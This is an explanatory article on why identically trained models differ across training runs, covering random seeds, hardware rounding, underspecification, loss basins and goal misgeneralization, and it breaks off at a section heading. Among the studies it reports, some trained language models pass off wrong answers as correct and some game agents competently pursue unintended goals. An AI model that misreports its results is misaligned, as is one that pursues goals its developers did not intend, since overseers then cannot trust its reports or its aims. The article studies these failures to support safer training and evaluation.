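# Run-to-run variance in the values and dispositions of identically trained models

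## What varies when the same model is trained twice?

Two models trained on the same data, with the same objective and settings, usually still differ because the training program uses random numbers, for instance to set the network's starting values and to shuffle the examples. The models tend to differ only slightly on the tests that developers normally run, but they can differ much more on inputs unlike the training data.

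Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recogniser six times, changing only the random numbers. The six copies' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on new recordings from the audiobook collection used in training. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the error rates of two of the copies differed by 8.57 points.

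Chance in training can affect a model's skills, such as recognizing spoken words, and also what it tends to do when it could do several things, such as whether it admits a mistake, refuses a dangerous request, or pursues the goal its developers intended. Large training runs are expensive, so a developer typically does one and tests the resulting model. If values vary between runs, a good result for that model is weak evidence about the next model trained the same way.

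### Basic terms

A *training recipe* is everything a developer fixes before training: the data, the objective, the architecture (the network's layout) and the settings. A *run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model. A *seed* is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to generate random numbers, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Inputs are *in-distribution* if they resemble the training data and *out-of-distribution* if they differ from it in some relevant way, as Common Voice differs from audiobooks.

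Language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* then teaches it behaviours such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages after pretraining: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Developers intend some of these stages to shape a model's values.

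Each stage can have its own seed, so "ten seeds" may mean ten full pretraining runs or ten short fine-tunings of one base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate seeds for the two stages to study refusal in one-billion-parameter models. The pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the later examples. Repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating fine-tuning, which is why most direct evidence on this subject comes from small models. An earlier group spent about 15,000 GPU-hours pretraining each of ten seven-billion-parameter models.

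A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, measured as a rate over many trials. A *value failure* is a run whose model, by a stated test and threshold, competently acts on goals or priorities its developers did not intend. The choice of threshold can change how many runs count as failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. Across runs, the model passed off a wrong answer as correct in 9 to 28 per cent of failed attempts. If false claims of success are the test, all 20 runs are value failures at a threshold of 5 per cent, and none are at 30 per cent.

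### Where the randomness enters

Randomness enters a training run at five points. The first is the starting weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which the program sets at random before pretraining. Fine-tuning usually starts from existing weights, which can remove this source of variation completely. Ginjala and colleagues started all six copies of their recogniser from identical weights and still got a spread of 8.57 points.

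The order of the training data also varies. A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples, so a different order produces a different series of adjustments. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step so that it does not come to rely on any one of them. Chang and colleagues did not use dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues retrained four of their copies without it, 78 per cent of the spread remained in their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups.

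Reinforcement learning adds a fourth source of variance because the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chance partly determines which answers it writes. To isolate this effect, Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at its halfway point and restarted it from there ten times, changing only the random draws used to generate later answers. The ten resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, which had a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

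The last source of variance is the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different hardware combines the pieces in different orders.

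A seed controls the starting weights, data order, dropout and sampling, but not rounding. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), developers can only switch variation from rounding on or off, and in one test of a single operation it changed the output by 0.003 per cent. Such small differences can still grow during training. Feng and colleagues held the seed fixed and changed only how the processor divided each batch into smaller pieces, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the rate of admitted failures ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. When they repeated one of the six exactly, they got a bit-for-bit identical model all five times.

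Training a model again from the same seed does not guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed. They compared the models by which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) worked on each, and the new models resembled the original only slightly more than a model from a different seed did.

Engineers can now remove the variation that hardware causes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that fixes the order of the sums with little loss of speed, which makes a computation repeatable on the same machines. Getting identical bits on different kinds of hardware is harder, and Donaghy and colleagues used about five times the normal amount of computation to do it. A recipe's outcome is still as much a matter of chance with either method, because repeating a run reproduces only one of the models that the recipe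 might have produced, and the others remain unknown.

The variance from each source of randomness does not simply add up, so it is hard to say which source contributes most. Almost any small disturbance seems to be enough to change how a run turns out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on 300-million-parameter language models, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the training objective's measure of error) was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent contributions would have combined to about 0.0105. Five models give only a rough estimate, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found the same pattern in image classifiers with 4,000 runs per condition. After one pass through the data, any single source produced 60 to 75 per cent of the variance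 in accuracy that all three tested sources produced together.

### Answers, prompts and runs

People often confuse three kinds of variation in a model's answers. A model may answer the same question differently each time because it samples its words at random. Its chance of giving a bad answer also varies between questions, because some are harder or more tempting than others. Finally, training the model again with the same recipe can change the whole pattern of good and bad answers.

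Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between answers from variation between questions by means of the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a score into the part between groups and the average part within them. Wang counts training seeds with the variation between answers, as one more thing that could alter the reply to a fixed question. That is reasonable for comparing benchmark scores. For values it buries the quantity of interest, because nobody who uses a model ever meets the average over runs. Applying the same law once more gives the runs a term of their own:

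*total variance = variance between runs + average variance between prompts within a run + average variance between answers to one prompt*

More answers per prompt average out the last term and more prompts average out the middle one, but neither reduces the first, the spread between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the usual error bar on one run's result became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. A study of a single model cannot measure this spread. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), an analysis of one Minecraft-playing agent, compares this limit to running a biology lab "with a single rat".

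An invented example shows why the first term matters. A developer uses each of two recipes to train 100 models, and asks every model 1,000 questions. With recipe A, every model gives a bad answer 1 per cent of the time. With recipe B, 95 models never give a bad answer, and the other five give one 20 per cent of the time.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers among all 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
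| Average rate of bad answers | 1% | 1% |
| Rate in the worst run | 1% | 20% |
| Variance of a single answer (bad = 1, good = 0) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Part of that variance between runs | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Value failures, if the threshold is 5% | 0 | 5 |

When answers are pooled across runs, the two recipes look identical, even in their variance. But a developer who trains only one model with recipe A will see about ten bad answers in the test, whichever run it is. With recipe B, the developer will most likely see none and conclude that the recipe is safe. Even five runs of recipe B would all come out clean 77% of the time. If the developer does release one of the bad models, every copy will have the same fault.

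A and B are equally bad on average if each bad answer does the same small amount of damage. But B is worse if a model that keeps acting on a wrong priority can cause harm that scattered errors cannot, and the average rate does not show this difference.

### Equal scores, different answers

Runs with the same score can also differ in their answers to individual test items, which averages don't show. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about three billion), with ten seeds on each of a dozen standard language tests. For each test they computed the average accuracy and its standard deviation across seeds, which the paper labels a variance. They also measured what they call consistency, the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer, right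 or wrong. The reported figure is the average over all 45 pairs of the ten runs.

In one of the tests, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Llama's accuracy averaged 84.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The seed therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, the usual measure, but two runs agreed on only 90.3 per cent of the items. Both were right on 79.2 per cent and both wrong on 11.2 per cent. On the remaining items, nearly one in ten, one run was right and the other wrong. Each run was right on about half of these, so their scores were nearly equal. On a test of word meanings, two runs of RoBERTa disagreed on almost one item in five, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

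Accuracy only loosely limits how much two runs can disagree. If two models each answer a fraction *a* of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, where *a* is at least one half, they must agree on at least 2*a* − 1 of the questions and may agree on all of them. At 60 per cent accuracy, agreement can be as low as 20 per cent.

None of these tests measures values, but two models could also get the same score on a test of values while failing different items. Each might refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, with no overlap between the five that one complies with and the five that the other does.

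### Values or skill

On another of the same tests, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, RoBERTa averaged 73 per cent with a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Some runs had clearly learned the task far better than others. Such differences in competence can mislead a test of values. Unless someone checks, a model that cannot reach its intended goal will look like one with strange priorities. The two problems also need different remedies, because more or better training may fix incompetence but leave a competent model's wrong goal in place, or make the model better at pursuing it.

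Measuring preference and capability separately helps distinguish a difference in goals from a difference in capability. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for 512 agents that differed only in seed and were trained to reach a white line in a maze. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was highly capable, so its odd choice counts as a difference in goals. Another did worse than random movement in some mazes, so its choices there are not evidence of its goals.

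Two further checks help distinguish a different goal from a lack of skill. Brown and Young place an agent in a maze with two objects and record how often it reaches each one first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the unintended goal. An agent that does badly on the intended goal but well on the unintended one has kept its skill and is using it for a different goal.

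Differences in disposition are harder to separate from differences in skill in language models. In the 20 arithmetic runs of Feng and colleagues, the models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the test puzzles, so skill at the puzzles was largely intact, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. Detecting a wrong answer is also a skill, though, and Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a model that reported no failure had missed its error or had detected it without reporting it. When they inserted the blank line that comes before a report in the training examples, reports became more frequent and their rate varied less across runs. Adding a notice that the answer was wrong did not reduce the variation. This points more to a habit of reporting that some runs had kept and others had partly lost than to a difference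 in what the models could work out. Feng and colleagues treat their 19 runs at seven billion parameters as weaker evidence because success at the puzzles also varied more in those runs.

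## Why do runs that agree on familiar inputs differ on unfamiliar ones?

A network learns by lowering its loss on the training examples. With *n* examples, this measure of error is usually an average:

*L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]*

Here *f* is the function the network computes, each *x* is an input, each *y* is the correct answer, and *ℓ* is the penalty for the gap between *f(x)* and *y*. The formula includes only training inputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on all *n* examples have the same loss, even if they give opposite outputs on every other input.

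### Rules that coincide on the training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every acceptable string in the training data was properly nested, like (()), and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like )). Two rules sort such data perfectly. A counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. The rules conflict on strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested, and the training data contained no such strings.

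All 270 networks, the largest with about 153,000 parameters, correctly classified at least 99 per cent of new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings for which the counting rule and the nesting rule give different answers. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule would, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, as the nesting rule would. Most of the others fell in between.

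The 270 networks came from 18 recipes with 15 runs each, so differences in settings explain part of this spread. To isolate the effect of chance, Li and colleagues held the settings fixed and compared three runs that differed only in starting weights, or only in the order of the data. The two sources of randomness had about equal effects. Accuracy on the conflicting strings, scored by the nesting rule, often varied by 10 points or more among the three runs, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. Accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed.

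A held-out test does not reveal the difference if its questions come from the same distribution as the training data. If two rules disagree on one familiar input in a thousand, their expected scores on such a test can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. On a test made only of inputs where they disagree, their scores can differ by 100 points.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition its usual name. A recipe is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine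 the growth rate but not β and D separately. In an invented example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 12 per cent in the second.

Models can also fail on new inputs because the training data favour a wrong rule, which is a separate problem from underspecification. If grass helps a classifier recognize blurred cows, every run that scores well will use the grass and do badly with cows on a beach. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and retraining on the same data will not fix it. An underspecified recipe, by contrast, can produce some models that handle the beach well, but the usual score does not distinguish them from the rest.

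One study compared 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers (about 25 million parameters each) that differed only in random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in language a year earlier, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

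On new MNLI examples, the runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the items on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This assumption often works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would score 50 per cent on these swapped pairs, but the runs' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

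The runs differed on only some kinds of unfamiliar sentence. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every run scored at least 93 per cent. When the second sentence wrongly turned a passive into an active ("the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers), every run scored between 0 and 4 per cent. This uniform failure looks structural. The subject-object swaps seem to be a mixed case. Their average score, far below chance, suggests that the training data favoured the shortcut, but the wide spread between runs shows that the data did not determine how much each run would rely on it.

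McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. As remedies, they propose using an architecture that favours the intended kind of rule, or adding training data that covers more kinds of sentence so that fewer minima correspond to the shortcut.

### How a tiny difference grows

Training changes the weights in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on the current weights. Two networks with slightly different weights therefore take slightly different steps, which can shrink or widen the difference between their weights.

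An example with a single weight *w* shows how runs can diverge. If the loss is (*w*² − 1)²/4, it has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1, with a hump between them at 0. With a step size of 0.1, training adds 0.1 × (*w* − *w*³) to the weight each time. Near the top of the hump the cubed term is negligible, so each step multiplies *w* by about 1.1. If one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, the gap between them is more than 100 times as wide after 50 steps. The first run finishes at 1 and the second at −1, with the same loss.

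In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make training runs of a real network diverge. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then repeated the run with one weight changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74 and 25.56 per cent. After two passes they were 33.45 and 31.12, and after three 41.27 and 30.85. Both networks finished at about 90 per cent accuracy, but they were still different networks. Over many repetitions, a change of this size produced roughly as much variation as any other source of randomness.

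Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, confirmed that a tiny change to the starting weights can make two runs differ almost as much as different seeds do. When a single starting weight was multiplied by 1.001, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images after 128 passes through the data, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. Because one small change produces nearly all of the disagreement, combining several sources of randomness adds little more. Summers and Dinneen did not see this effect in single-layer networks, where the loss has only one valley and the altered run stayed close to the original.

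When in training does this happen? Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data in an identical order. To compare the results, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If A and B are the two networks and α is the share of A, the *barrier* between them is the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of

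*L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]*

When the barrier is near zero, the loss stays low all the way from one network to the other, so both lie in the same valley, or *basin*. A high barrier means they lie in different basins.

Altering one weight at the very start of training was enough to send the copies to different basins, but the same alterations made 0.5 per cent of the way through produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only an alteration about a tenth as large as the starting weights had any effect on the barrier. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies were the same network with its neurons in a different order, which would make the barrier meaningless, but reordering the neurons to match did not lower it. Wider, shallower networks and a gentler start to training made the copies more alike but did not remove the early sensitivity. The distance between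 the copies did not grow exponentially over training, so the example with one weight captures only part of what happens in a large network.

These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness only afterwards. The runs' final accuracy varied almost as much as when the randomness was present from the start, and Summers and Dinneen concluded that early training is not especially sensitive. But they left the randomness on until the end, while Kwok and colleagues altered the weights only once. The two groups also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks can share a basin and still answer particular inputs differently, so the early moments of training may determine the basin without determining every behaviour. The experiment by Feng and colleagues is consistent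 with this, since copies of one run restarted from its halfway point still differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, which ought to be well past the sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Longer pretraining made their small image classifiers more stable, but it did not always do so for language models. They fine-tuned versions of BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the barriers were highest for the version with the most pretraining. OLMo, a larger open language model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining fits the network so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they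 did not test this.

### Separate basins, different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether networks separated by a barrier also behave differently, using McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs. They took the five runs that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst, and blended their weights in pairs. The barriers were low between runs from the same group and high between runs from different groups.

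They then sorted all 100 runs into clusters, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. Models in the larger cluster took some account of sentence structure but used other shortcuts. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models trained to detect duplicate questions also formed clusters, which differed in how they handled rearranged words. Models trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical formed clusters too. This was surprising at the time because image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network had usually ended up in a single basin.

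The match between basin and rule is good but not perfect. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the 100 BERTs by rule as essentially equivalent to sorting them by basin. Juneja and colleagues are more cautious. They found that models near the edge of the better cluster behaved a little more like those in the other one, and that cluster membership explained only some of the unusually high and low scores. The clusters also differed in accuracy on familiar MNLI examples, so part of what separates the basins may be visible on familiar data, even though the runs' accuracies there spanned only 1.2 points.

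### Outcomes that fall into two groups

If runs settle into a few distinct basins, their scores on unfamiliar inputs may form separate clusters rather than one cluster around the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds for each model size. None of the smallest models could do it. At larger sizes, runs either mostly failed or mostly succeeded, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one model of each size could easily have mistaken this gradual rise in the chance of success for a sudden jump in ability.

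Exact-match scoring could create such a split artificially, because it gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any single digit of the answer, and still found two groups.

They also tested a setup closer to a modern language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. With 5 per cent exam questions, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all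 80 runs scored around the guessing level or above.

Runs of a version with 1.5 billion parameters did not split at 10 per cent. Size alone may not explain this, because Zhao and colleagues also gave the larger model five passes through the data and the smaller one two. The larger model did split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer exam questions. A bigger model or more relevant data seems to move the point at which runs split, and other abilities may still lie near that point.

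These findings are about abilities, not values, and the Qwen experiment re-randomized only the top of an otherwise identical model. Still, if a disposition split this way, the average across runs would hide the bad group, as in the invented example of recipe B.

### The argument that runs barely differ

Jordan argues that much of the variation people see between runs does not reflect a difference between the models. If a recipe yields 94.0 per cent accuracy with one seed and 95.0 with another, the second model may be no better than the first. Jordan tested this by training small image classifiers 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

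Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves to test whether some seeds produced better models. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so picking the best-scoring seed would have gained almost nothing on new images of the same kind.

Errors on different images also behaved as if they were independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. So each run gets a somewhat different set of hard images wrong, and on a finite test some runs miss more of them than others by chance.

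For a task with two possible answers, this reasoning leads to a formula. Jordan assumes that the runs are *calibrated* as a group, which means that among all the inputs where a share *q* of runs answer "yes", "yes" is correct for the same share of inputs. For example, where 70 per cent of runs answer "yes", "yes" is correct 70 per cent of the time. Earlier work had found this to be approximately true.

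- A randomly chosen run is wrong if it answers "yes" when the truth is "no", or the reverse. The probability is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, or 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- Across runs, the variance of being right or wrong on that input is *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half the error probability.
- Averaged over all inputs, the variance per input is therefore half of the recipe's error rate.
- With *n* test inputs and independent errors, the variance of the average score is the variance per input divided by *n*.

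Adding the part that comes from real differences between models gives the full result:

*expected variance of test accuracy = error rate / (2n) + (1 − 1/n) × variance of true accuracy*

True accuracy is accuracy on an unlimited supply of inputs from the test distribution. If it hardly varies between runs, the second term almost disappears. A recipe with a 10 per cent error rate and 10,000 test inputs should then have a standard deviation in test accuracy of about 0.22 points, even if all its models are equally good. Jordan tested the simplified formula, error rate / (2*n*), on 511 two-way tasks made by regrouping the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

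The formula can also be used to estimate how much runs really differ in accuracy, by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the variance measured between runs. For fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 percentage points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation on the test set.

The argument is convincing for what it covers, and it changes how one should read McCoy and colleagues' result. For tasks with three possible answers, such as MNLI, Jordan proves that the variance is at least the error rate divided by 3*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. With 9,815 items and an error rate of about 16 per cent, the standard deviation should be at least 0.23 points, and 100 runs should span about 1.2 points through noise alone, which matches the actual span of 1.2 points. Noise cannot explain the variation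 on the subject-object swaps, though. Even on a test with only 100 sentences, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the actual standard deviation across runs was 17 points.

Jordan names two exceptions, unstable fine-tuning and distribution shift. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the standard BERT and its larger version on a small paraphrase task, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the standard model and 2.08 for the larger one. For distribution shift, Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers (about 12 million parameters each) on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five sets of images.

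| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, line drawings | 0.257 |

The variation on sketches is more than seven times that on ordinary photographs. It is still small in absolute terms, and far smaller than the spread in McCoy and colleagues' runs. Distribution shift makes real differences between runs more likely, but their size depends on the task and the kind of shift.

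Jordan points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits the rise in variance, but does not claim to know the cause. In a simple linear classifier, training changes the weight on a feature only when that feature is present in an example. If a feature never occurs in the training data, its weight keeps its random initial value. That weight affects the classifier's answer only when an input contains the feature, so the answers to those inputs depend partly on the seed.

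Runs that did better on one shifted test set were generally no better on another. The one clear exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, but the correlation was weak even there (R² = 0.14). If dispositions behave the same way, a run that passes one unusual test of its values may be no more likely than other runs to pass a different one.

Jordan's main conclusion is about average accuracy on inputs like the training data. A model's behavior in a rare situation barely affects that average, so we can infer little about values from the conclusion.

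### Does the route matter?

*Path dependence* is the idea that the kind of model training produces depends on the route training takes. At the extreme of no path dependence, the training process favours certain rules, perhaps the simplest ones that fit the data, and every run eventually finds them. At the extreme of strong path dependence, chance events early in training commit a run to one of several rules, and later training refines that rule without replacing it.

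Whether runs agree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the training recipe. Among Li and colleagues' bracket networks, all 60 runs with a single layer and *weight decay* (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) ended with the counting rule, while networks with three layers covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' runs agree when the model is very small or there is plenty of relevant data, but differ between those extremes.

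Juneja and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for path dependence. To test whether models that relied on word overlap merely needed more training, they tracked the duplicate-question models during training. Models near the boundary between the two clusters drifted towards the better one. Those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly settled in it, so more training would probably not have moved them out of it.

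How a developer should check a model during training depends on whether the route training takes affects the final model. If it does not, an undesirable rule halfway through is no great cause for alarm, because later training will replace it if the recipe is good. If the recipe is bad, restarting the run will not help. The useful checks are those at the end, and their results should also hold for other runs of the same recipe. If the route does matter, an early check could identify a bad run while the developer can still stop or redirect it. But the result would apply only to that run, so every new run would need its own checks. Juneja and colleagues take this second view and suggest that it may be possible to detect early in training which shortcut a model will end up with.

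Testing the bracket networks early in training could have been misleading. At the start, most of them rejected nearly all of the conflicting strings because they were rejecting almost anything unusual. The nesting rule also requires rejecting these strings, so a developer who tested the networks then would have thought they had learned it. Many later came to accept such strings. Those that did end with the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the familiar data, so an early test could also fail a network that would later learn the rule.

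A rule learned early in training can also persist without affecting performance on familiar inputs. Many of the single-layer networks seemed to judge conflicting strings by their first bracket alone for a time. That rule gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong, so the networks had to stop relying on it for familiar strings. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 runs still used it on the conflicting strings at the end of training, while getting at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. Li and colleagues think that the networks kept the mechanism for the early rule, and that later training suppressed it only where the data required. If they are right, good results on ordinary tests are not enough to establish that a bad rule seen during training has gone. It would be safer to test the finished model on inputs where that rule would change its answers.

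Looking inside a network may help predict its behaviour when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs to try. Li and colleagues searched the networks with two or three layers for *attention heads* whose activity tracked nesting on familiar strings. Attention heads are components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on. Of the networks with such a head, 96 per cent rejected most of the conflicting strings, but the search found no such head in about a third of the networks that did so. In 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions, a similar sign was right 76 per cent of the time and missed 15 per cent of the cases.

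The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled one type of head, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely, not less. The link was a statistical regularity across many runs, and the researchers could find it only because they already knew how a large population of trained networks behaved on the conflicting strings. A developer with a single large model has no such population and would have to hope that a regularity found in small models also holds in the large one.

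## Do identically trained agents pursue different goals?

When an agent in a game takes many actions in a row that lead efficiently to the wrong object, it seems to have a different goal, rather than just giving a wrong answer as a network that sorts sentences would. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The first experiments on it did not study the role of chance, but later ones repeated the training many times and found that the random seed alone can change which object an agent goes for.

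### The coin and the yellow line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

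An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. The trained agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin probably attracted them slightly. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2 per cent of levels were far more likely to go for it.

The agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall, rather than to get the coin. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

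An agent loses little reward in training by pursuing a wrong goal that rarely conflicts with the right one, just as a network loses little accuracy on familiar inputs by following a wrong rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if the conflicts are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still come within a small margin of the best average score. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, so the architecture and chance may determine which goal an agent learns.

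The same paper proposes training on whichever levels leave the agent furthest below the best achievable score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so it would train on them more often. In small grid worlds this worked better than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal. The method requires a reward that is correct on those rare levels.

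Work on seeds started from another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. They reported consistent behaviour across several seeds in all their experiments.

### A hundred agents from one recipe

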